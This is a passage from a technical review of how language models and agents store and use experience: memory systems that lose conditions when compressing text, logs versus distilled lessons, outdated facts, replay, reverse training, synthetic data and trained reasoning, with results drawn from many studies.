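The system had saved that Thorne builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart, but it had lost the threshold, so the model answered that Thorne probably wouldn't start a full new build but might tinker. The correct answer was no. In another case, Captain Aurelio recites a naval proverb only when someone offers him black tea. The system kept the proverb but lost the exact condition. When asked about a scenario where someone offered him biscuits and no drink, the model answered "maybe" instead of no.

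Garg and colleagues also tested a harder version that spread each rule across three sentences. All four memory systems in the study lost or altered important details when they compressed these texts. One of them, Mem0, which extracts separate facts, also failed to save many details from longer descriptions.

For comparison, the researchers built a store that kept every conversation word for word. It couldn't lose a condition by summarising, and it did best on the questions about conditions. It did worst on questions that needed several facts from separate conversations, because it had to find all of them. In one example of this difficulty, a memory system had stored that Carlos loves rainy afternoons, that rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and that banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. When asked what Carlos ends up doing on the afternoons he loves, the system retrieved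 only the first fact.

Using a stronger model to write the memories helped little. Retrieving more memories helped mainly when the search had been missing relevant ones, since retrieval can't recover a condition that the stored memories no longer contain. Garg and colleagues wrote the questions to provoke failures, so the results don't show how common these failures are in everyday use.

### Logs compared with lessons

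Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, compared logs of past attempts with lessons drawn from the same experience. The lessons came from three published methods, one of which they tested in two versions. These are the success rates on ALFWorld:

| Model | No memory | All logs | Lessons, range across methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54% | 90% | 58–85% |
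| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 81% | 48–60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 92% | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4 mini reached 92% with 64 logs instead of all of them. Agents can therefore gain a lot from past solutions without changing their weights. The gains were smaller on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. Using all the logs raised GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 52% to 59% but lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's from 68% to 66%. One of the lesson methods raised Haiku's to 74%.

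Lessons did the most harm when the model kept rewriting them. Zhang and colleagues took 19 grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model updated its lessons after each puzzle, using the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved every one. It had the same solutions in both cases, so the damage came from the repeated updates.

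The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the usual effect, because the researchers chose puzzles on which the model had a perfect score. On a broader set of 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least some of the time, average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds.

Zhang's page *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs* shows how a lesson can become less useful as it is updated. The task was to recolour the largest object in a grid. An early version of the lesson gave "max size" as an example of the property to look for, but by round 50 the lesson referred only to an unspecified numerical attribute of each object. Like the memory of Thorne, it had kept the general pattern and lost the detail that determined the answer.

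To find out which part of the process caused the damage, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do at each update:

| What the model could do with its memory | Accuracy on grid puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
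| Keep the original records | 76.6% |

Hiding the earlier lessons helped a lot, which suggests that mistakes in old lessons influenced the new ones. The remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% suggests that the model lost some information the first time it summarised a record.

Agents that managed their own memory also improved and then got worse. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% without memory to a peak of 40%, then fell to 18% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, so it kept part of its gain. Because a peak is the highest of several noisy scores, some later decline is likely even if the memory doesn't deteriorate. But that can't explain why GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek ended about 10 points below their scores without memory.

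Complete logs have a practical limit because they keep growing. Zhang and colleagues put all the stored logs into the input, so their agents did not have to search. Ding and colleagues cite one benchmark in which replaying old episodes worked poorly because irrelevant ones filled the input. In another, giving a model its recent history worked better than several purpose-built memory systems. Keeping the original logs seems a sensible default, but an agent with years of experience will need a way to select from them.

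### When a stored fact is out of date

An agent that keeps everything also keeps facts that are no longer true. If a customer moves house, the store contains two addresses, and both match a question about the customer's address. *StaleBench* (2026) tested similarity search on real facts that had changed over time. The search returned the old version 53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

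Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested whether such errors affect what agents do. Their agents handled customer support, IT operations and personal-assistant tasks. In the hardest tasks, a user gave the agent a fact, changed it in a later session, and then made a request that depended on the latest value. GPT-4.1 mini had these success rates across the three kinds of work:

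| Memory | Success with updated facts |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Similarity search over past records | 35–70% |
| All past transcripts, in order | 95–100% |
| Extracted facts, with old values overwritten | 75–100% |
| Summary rewritten after each session | 70–100% |
| Overwritten facts plus similarity search | 50–80% |

The agent scored zero without memory because the researchers made sure that it could not find the necessary fact anywhere else. The full transcripts contained every outdated value, yet the agents did very well with them because the order showed which value was the latest. Keeping old records is therefore less of a problem than retrieving them without their order. Full transcripts were expensive, however, and agents with them succeeded only 60% of the time on a customer-support task that required several facts at once, although all the facts were in the input.

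An agent that overwrites old values avoids confusion about which one is current, but it can't answer questions about the past. After a customer moves, for example, someone may need the old address to find out where a lost parcel went. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that rewrote its memories in place answered only 42% of questions about earlier values correctly.

Web agents can lose useful information within a few steps. *AMBER* (2026) compared an agent that overwrites its memory with one that only adds to it. When a website rejected an action, the overwriting agent's memory still contained the error message two steps later in 25.6% of runs, and five steps later in 0.8%. This agent repeated the invalid action an average of 1.95 times after the first rejection, compared with 1.29 times for the agent that only added to its memory.

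Correcting a fact may also leave behind conclusions that the agent drew from the old version. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 90.7% of questions correctly when the store held both the corrected fact and an outdated conclusion. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%. To remove outdated conclusions reliably, a system needs to track which conclusions depend on which facts.

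An agent can retrieve the right memory and still fail to act on it. In Mishra and Mishra's tests with updated facts, the similarity search returned the latest value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of them. The automatic check sometimes missed a value that the agent had reformatted, so the true number may be slightly higher.

### Separating the model, the memory and the task

Two memories of the same general kind can perform very differently. Mishra and Mishra first made summaries by cutting text short. When they had a language model write the summaries instead, success with updated facts in customer support rose from 0% to 100%. But when a language model replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts, success on IT tasks that required several facts fell from 100% to 40%. A comparison between summaries and extracted facts can therefore depend more on how well developers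 built each one than on the form of the memory.

Comparisons between agents from different developers are even harder to interpret, because the model, instructions and memory usually all differ. EBR-bench reduces this problem by comparing a model with itself, but it doesn't vary the form of memory. Zhang and colleagues did vary it, keeping the model and past experience the same, so their study is better evidence that the form matters. The best form also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with logs than with lessons on ALFWorld, but on AppWorld it did better with one kind of lesson than with logs.

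These tests also provide little evidence about latent learning, because the agents mostly reused experience for the purpose it had served before. In ALFWorld, the agent received logs of household chores before doing more of them, and the users in Mishra and Mishra's tasks mentioned facts that they wanted the agent to use later. The questions about earlier values in *PACMI* come closer to testing latent learning, since the old value had no obvious further use when the system replaced it. But to answer them, the agent mainly has to recall that value, not apply it to a new kind of task.

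## Experiments with replay, added training data and reasoning

An episodic memory searches a store of documents and supplies text when a question arrives. Developers can also repeat old examples in a model's training, add new ones, or train the model to write out reasoning before it answers. None of these three methods requires a document search when the question arrives.

### Replay and forgetting

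Replay mixes old examples into training on a new task. The small bird network learned about both the robin and the penguin in a similar way, by alternating between them.

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, tested the idea on three tasks in simulated 3D rooms. A single network trained on each task in turn, then started again with the first. Under their method, CLEAR, half the training data came from new play and half from stored play. CLEAR also penalised the network if its choices and value estimates for the stored play drifted from the ones it had made at the time. These are average scores over the whole of training:

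| Training | Finding objects | Collecting objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One task after another | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| One after another, with CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without the penalty | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |

A separate network for each task did about as well as one network trained on all three at once, so the tasks did not conflict. The low scores without replay therefore came from forgetting, and replay removed most of it.

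Replay normally requires the old data, which outsiders seldom have for a language model. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found that a model can generate a substitute. Before training on new data, they froze a copy of the model and sampled text from it. They then added a term to the loss:

*L* = *L*(new data) + *λ* · *D*(old model, new model)

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's predictions on the sampled text have moved from the old model's. If the old model gave two possible next words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the new one gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is

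0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

It is zero if the predictions have not changed. The setting *λ* controls how heavily such changes count.

The researchers trained a model with 2 million weights on four tasks in turn, including adding, reversing and sorting digits. Ordinary training destroyed its accuracy on the earlier tasks, but replaying examples the model had generated itself prevented any forgetting. They also taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. They generated the replay text by giving the model only the start-of-document marker and letting it continue. With the divergence penalty, the model learned Verilog and kept nearly all its accuracy on three tests of general knowledge.

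The penalty worked equally well on text from another model's training data. Ordinary next-token training on that text made the model forget more than it did with no replay, possibly because it then had to learn the text as well, whereas the penalty only required its predictions to stay the same.

Replay can't add capacity to a network that is already full. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, then taught it Spanish. The model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, however strong the penalty. A model of the same size with much less earlier training could learn Spanish without getting worse at English.

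Other recent work also suggests that replay helps models retain what they have learned. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model with 560 million weights trained with replay performed similarly to a model with 1 billion weights trained without it. *Replay on Demand* (2026) measures forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on old text and adds replay as needed. This method substantially reduced forgetting compared with no replay.

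### Does replay help with anything new?

Most of these experiments measure whether a model keeps its old abilities. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, measured performance on the new task instead. They trained models with 150 million weights on general web text, then on 4 million tokens from a target subject, with or without more web text mixed in. The extra web text lowered the loss on new examples from the target subject.

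They expressed the benefit as data efficiency, where 1.5 means that training without replay would need 1.5 times as much target data to do as well. With the best amount of replay, data efficiency was 1.87 for following instructions, 1.49 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. In larger models, with 8 billion weights, replay improved accuracy by up to 4.5% on web navigation and up to 2% on questions in Basque.

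Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay helps. It slightly reduces the instability at the start of fine-tuning, and it may keep the model from fitting accidental features of a small dataset. Replay helped most when the model had seen little of the target subject before. When 75% of the target data was already in pre-training, replay no longer helped and sometimes did harm.

Replay does not always benefit the new task. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), raising the share of general text from 0% to 50% steadily reduced both forgetting and the model's adaptation to medical text. The two studies use different data and set up the comparison differently, so the best amount of replay probably has to be found by experiment.

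When replay helps, it improves performance on new examples of the kind of task the model is training on. This is generalisation in the basic sense, but not latent learning. Replaying "Plato taught Aristotle" strengthens the forward link again but leaves the backward link unchanged, as in the table of four names. To strengthen the backward link too, replay would have to change the examples or the task that goes with them.

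### Practising goals that nobody has set

Some of the rodent replay described earlier can follow routes the animal has never taken. *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm based on a similar idea, called Multitask Preplay. While replaying an episode, the agent picks a goal it could have reached but did not pursue. It then simulates pursuing it and learns from the simulation.

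The agent stores the result in the weights of a network that estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*, *g*), the return from taking action *a* in state *s* when the goal is *g*. Each step of real or simulated experience moves this estimate towards

*r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′, *g*)

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, the maximum is over the next action *a*′, and *γ* makes distant rewards count for less.

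Suppose the red sphere that the agent passed on its way to the blue pyramid is three moves from a junction on the agent's route, reaching the sphere earns a reward of 1, and *γ* is 0.9. After enough simulated walks, the last move to the sphere has a value of 1, the move before it 0.9, and the move away from the junction 0.81. If the agent started four moves before the junction, its first move has a value of about 0.53. If the sphere later becomes the goal, the agent can follow the highest values without planning a route or recalling the original walk.

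An older method, Hindsight Experience Replay, also learns about other goals from old episodes. It treats places the agent reached as if they had been its goals. This doesn't help with a sphere three moves off the route, because the agent never made those moves.

Carvalho and colleagues compared the algorithm with people in experiments on grid mazes, with 100 participants in each. In one experiment, a shortcut to a new object opened after training. The shortcut took 55 steps, and a route that reused part of a familiar path took 61. People reused the familiar path 62.8% of the time. The agent with Multitask Preplay reached the object 97.7% of the time and reused the path 99.5% of the time. Hindsight Experience Replay reached the object only 5.6% of the time. An algorithm that planned at the moment of choice succeeded about as often as people, but reused the path 39% of the time.

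The researchers conclude that Multitask Preplay matches people best. But on path reuse, the human figure is closer to the planner's 39% than to 99.5%, so people may use both planning and preplay. Response times are better evidence that people prepare in advance. In another experiment, participants started either at a junction they had passed in training or in an unfamiliar part of the maze. The new object was equally far from both starting points, and nobody had walked the route to it from the junction. People still made their first move faster at the junction, even when they had not known during training which object they would have to find. Carvalho and colleagues call this evidence indirect, since they can't tell from a fast response what someone simulated earlier.

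They also trained agents in Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and tested them in 10,000 new worlds. When trained on many worlds, Multitask Preplay generalised better than the other methods. But the agent received a list of the subtasks available in each state and had a perfect simulator of the game, whereas a real agent would have to learn one. The advantage also depended on certain tasks tending to occur together, and performance fell when the researchers removed that regularity.

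This method looks well suited to the latent goals in Lampinen and colleagues' simulated mazes, because the agent could practise walking to all 20 objects instead of 15. But the agent would have to recognise each object as a possible goal in advance, whereas with a stored record of the walk it could do so later.

### Training on text in reverse

For language models, the simplest way to add backward facts is to reverse the text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once in normal order and once backwards. The model still predicts one token after another, but reversing "Plato taught Aristotle" gives "Aristotle taught Plato", which trains it to predict "Plato" after "Aristotle", a prediction the original order doesn't train.

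A reversed sentence may be false if read as ordinary English. Golovneva and colleagues compare reversed text to a second language, which the model can usually identify from its syntax. The model then has to apply what it learns in that language to ordinary questions.

Names of several words cause trouble. Reversing "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother" word by word produces "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which the model must then put back in order. The researchers therefore tried keeping names intact, or cutting the text into random segments and reversing only the order of the segments. They tested these methods on invented celebrities with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion weights. Each column gives accuracy on facts that the original training text stated in the opposite order:

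| Fine-tuning | Name, given the description | Description, given the name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Reversed, with names intact | 89.7% | 6.0% |
| Reversed in random segments | 99.0% | 70.0% |

Keeping names intact helped little with descriptions because their words were still reversed. Random segments of up to 25 tokens were often long enough to hold a whole description.

Another experiment used biographies of 100,000 invented people. After reverse training with names intact, a model given all six details about a person supplied the correct full name about 99% of the time, compared with 0% after ordinary training. Given only the birth date, it still scored 0%. Each biography began with the person's name, so the reversed version ended with it, and the model learned to predict the name only from all the details together. Someone with a copy of the biography could find the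 person by searching for the date.

The gains were also much smaller in pre-training. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion weights and asked them to name the celebrity child of a given parent. Reverse training raised accuracy from 0.9% to 3.6% on a single attempt, and from 3.9% to 10.4% when one correct answer in ten attempts was enough. The model without reverse training used the same amount of computation but saw twice as many different texts. These scores are far below 99%, though low scores are not surprising for small models without fine-tuning.

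Reverse training doubles the text a model has to process. Unlike the extra sentences about husbands and wives in Ma and colleagues' work, it doesn't require anyone to list the relations that users might reverse. But it addresses only the order of the text and gives the model no direct practice at combining facts from separate documents.

### Writing new documents from old ones

Synthetic continued pretraining uses a language model to expand a small collection of documents into a large one, then trains on the result. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) developed a version called EntiGraph in *Synthetic continued pretraining*. A model lists the important people, places and ideas in a document, then takes them in pairs and threes and writes about how they are related in that document. A list of 30 entries gives 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three, so the same facts can appear in many combinations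 and orders.

The researchers applied this to 265 articles and short books, using GPT-4 Turbo to turn their 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. They trained Llama 3 8B on the new text, then had it answer 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals without access to the originals. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%, which is more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave the original model.

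Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text. Simple paraphrases helped much less, and their benefit soon levelled off. Yang, Band and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since explaining how two ideas are related adds more than rewording the same sentence. Retrieval also worked better with the trained model than with the original one, so retrieval and training on synthetic text can complement each other.

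These experiments don't establish how much of the gain came from inference. GPT-4 Turbo was much more capable than the model trained on its text, and it may have written out many of the answers. The smaller model may therefore only have recalled conclusions that the larger one had already drawn, though this hardly matters to the user. The figures also come from one model with 8 billion weights in 2024, so they are poor evidence about whether retrieval still has the advantage today.

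### Turning inferences into training data

In a May 2025 study, Lampinen and colleagues used a model's ability to work with text in its input to improve what it learned from fine-tuning. They gave the model its training documents as input, asked it to write down what followed from them, and added its answers to the fine-tuning data.

The added training data came from two kinds of prompt. A local prompt asked the model for rewordings and inferences from a single sentence. For example, given "trillips are taller than zax", the model should write that zax are shorter than trillips. A global prompt gave the model the whole dataset and asked for all the logical consequences of one document in light of the rest. The dataset already contained all the information, but the extra computation put it into a form that fine-tuning could use.

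After this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well on the celebrity reversals as it did with the data in its input, and better on the nonsense comparisons, the syllogisms and many of the tests in the invented hierarchy. The method also helped a smaller version of the model. Categories remained difficult when the documents stated only their parent category.

Splitting the expanded documents into separate sentences also improved learning. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that when a document states the same fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns little from the second. Splitting documents without the added inferences sometimes made the results worse.

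A preliminary experiment with the invented mathematical transformations gave a less favourable result. With eight training examples, adding a short note that identified the type of expression helped when the note came before each answer, but not when it came after. This suggests that the model mainly used the note as a reasoning step when answering, and that the note did not change how the model stored the rule.

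The main drawback of adding training data is that someone has to decide in advance, or let a model decide, which consequences are worth writing out. The examples in the local prompt included reversals, and the researchers knew that reversals would be on the test. The global prompt was less specific, but no model can write out everything that follows from a large collection of articles. The 2,200 articles about the hierarchy form about 2.4 million pairs, and some conclusions require three or more articles.

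### Training a model to reason from stored facts

Chaudhry and colleagues tested whether a model could instead work out such consequences when asked. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could already reason at length, and a simplified version of the invented hierarchy with 350 categories.

The model first learned the facts by fine-tuning on 7,140 documents, mixed with its original training data for following instructions and reasoning. It then received a few examples of how to search its knowledge. Another Gemini model wrote these for 10 questions. The researchers prompted this second model to start from the subject of the question, recall facts about whatever it was considering and, if that failed, propose candidates and check them. They also asked it to make occasional mistakes and correct them. They gave it the right answers and discarded any reasoning that did not reach them.

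The last stage was reinforcement learning on 974 questions. Some required inferences, while others asked for facts stated directly in the documents. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, and training made successful attempts more likely.

For comparison, other copies of the model went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without writing any reasoning. One had only the original documents, and another also had added inferences like those in the 2025 study. Another model had the whole dataset in its input.

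The model had to list every valid answer to a question, and Chaudhry and colleagues scored the lists by F1:

*F*₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of the right answers that it gives. If there are five right answers and the model gives four answers, three of them right, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67. This is a stricter test than choosing one answer from a list. Ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on it until the researchers added reinforcement learning.

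Reasoning did much better than added data on questions that the model could answer by linking several facts. These included syllogisms, reversals with another route to the answer, and questions about a category for which the documents stated only the parent category. On syllogisms, reasoning did almost as well as putting all the documents in the input. For example, when asked about gruds, the model can recall that gruds are abmes, write this down, and then recall that abmes are rony. Each step uses a fact in the direction in which the model learned it.

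Added data gave better results than reasoning on strict reversals, where no such route exists. Chaudhry and colleagues think this is because the added text probably contained the statements being tested.

The next test used a second hierarchy with different names and some different properties. Fine-tuning had included its documents, but the added inferences and the reasoning practice had not covered it. On these facts, the copy with added data did no better than ordinary fine-tuning. The reasoning model did about as well as before, and it now beat the other copy even on strict reversals. It had learned a way of using its knowledge that also worked on facts it had not practised on.

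This is the clearest advantage of reasoning over added data, though both hierarchies had the same depth and branching, and the questions were of the same kinds. The experiment therefore shows that the skill transfers to new facts, but gives less evidence that it transfers to new kinds of question.

### Guessing and checking

The celebrity test shows why performance on strict reversals, even with reasoning, stayed well below the level reached with the documents in the input. The test required producing 30 of the 120 invented names from descriptions that had only followed those names in training.

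In one successful attempt, the model had to name a free-diver who had swum with the Kraken, a sea monster. It recalled what 22 other people were known for and rejected each of them before it reached Dominic Mullins. It had guessed names and checked each one in the forward direction, as a model might on a multiple-choice question, rather than recalling the name from the description.

This can fail at either stage. Suppose the model lists 30 of the 120 names at random and recognises the right one 80% of the time. Its chance of success is

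30/120 × 0.8 = 0.2

With 12,000 names, the same effort would succeed 0.2% of the time. A description may lead the model to likely names, which would improve the odds, but the model must still be able to produce the right one. Its checks are also unreliable. In the same successful attempt, it attributed one series of mystery novels to two different people.

The reasoning model did better with more attempts, but a user who gets several different names still has to know which one to believe. If the original sentence is available, searching for "Kraken" would find it without guessing.

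Reasoning may also help with a single fact in ways other than guessing and checking. Gekhman and colleagues (2026), cited by Chaudhry and colleagues, found that writing about related topics can help a model recall a fact, and that the extra computation helps to some extent whatever the text contains. Both effects could have contributed to the 40–65% recovery rate in WikiProfile. But they require a usable path to the fact, which ordinary training may never have created for a strict reversal.

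### Better recall without any reasoning

Reinforcement learning can improve recall even when a model answers immediately. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions without writing any reasoning. Another model judged whether each answer was correct, and training made correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. The researchers removed test questions about any fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the models could not have learned the answers during this training.

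These are results on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions:

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning on correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.15% | 29.45% | 46.39% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.79% | 25.39% | 36.91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.42% | 23.67% | 34.12% |

Across the models and question sets, the average relative gain was about 27%. Familiarity with the question style probably doesn't explain most of the gain, since ordinary fine-tuning would have provided that familiarity too. Prompting the original models to reason step by step also helped less. A model with 72 billion weights improved by a similar amount, from 34.64% to 49.61%.

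The training seems to have made existing knowledge easier to retrieve. If a model has probability *p* of giving the right answer on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An answer with a 3% chance per attempt appears at least once in 32 attempts about 62% of the time. After training, the model found the right answer in one or two attempts as often as it had in 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, the trained and untrained models performed much more similarly, so the untrained model could already produce most of the facts.

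Facts that the models rarely produced were the most useful for training. Yang, Zang and colleagues trained one set of models only on questions that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts. These questions made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone gave 83% of the improvement from the full data. The models answered some of them correctly during the many further attempts in training, and the reward then made those answers more common. The method still needs an occasional correct answer to reward. The models did not improve meaningfully on SimpleQA, a set of questions that the original models answered correctly only about 4–5% of the time.

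That requirement is a problem for the reversal curse, because if a model never produces the right name from a description, there is no success to reward. The experiments did not test facts known to appear in only one order. In the hierarchy of Chaudhry and colleagues, reinforcement learning without reasoning improved on ordinary fine-tuning, but reasoning added much more on questions that required several facts, where a model can recall the facts and still not make the inference.

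### Time, foresight and remaining failures

The remedies differ in when they need computation and in what developers must have ready:

| Remedy | When the extra work happens | What it needs in advance | What it still fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | During training | Old data, or a model that can generate it | New uses of a stored fact |
| Multitask Preplay | Between tasks | Possible goals and a good simulator | Goals the agent did not practise |
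| Reverse training | During training | A decision to train in both directions | Recall from one detail out of several |
| Synthetic documents | Before and during training | The documents that will matter | Connections that the writing model missed |
| Added inferences | Before and during training | The kinds of inference that will matter | Facts without added inferences |
| Trained reasoning | During training and at every question | Practice questions with answers | Most strict reversals |
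| Reinforcement learning for recall | During training | Questions with answers | Facts the model almost never produces |
| Retrieved memory | At every question | The original text and a search that can find it | Failed searches and misread evidence |

Added data takes a lot of computation to prepare but requires no extra computation when a question arrives. EntiGraph produced 455 million tokens before the model answered any questions. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question would produce as much text in 455,000 answers. Preparing data in advance therefore makes more sense for a small collection that people consult constantly than for a large archive where most documents may never come up. This comparison excludes the computation used for training, which both methods require.

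The methods also work together. In the 2025 study by Lampinen and colleagues, the model needed the original documents in its input to write the inferences it later learned. If a new kind of question becomes important, developers who have kept those documents can put them in the input immediately and use them to write new training data later. Developers who kept only the trained weights would have to rely on whatever the model can still recall.

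The experiments don't compare a trained reasoning model with one that has to search for its evidence. Chaudhry and colleagues put the entire dataset in the input, which avoids the search but also makes the model read a lot of irrelevant text. A fairer comparison would give both models the same facts and the same amount of computation per question, and let one of them search the original documents. Search would have to fail very often to lose its advantage on strict reversals, but a few failures might be enough to remove it on syllogisms, where reasoning from the weights did almost as well as having everything in the input.
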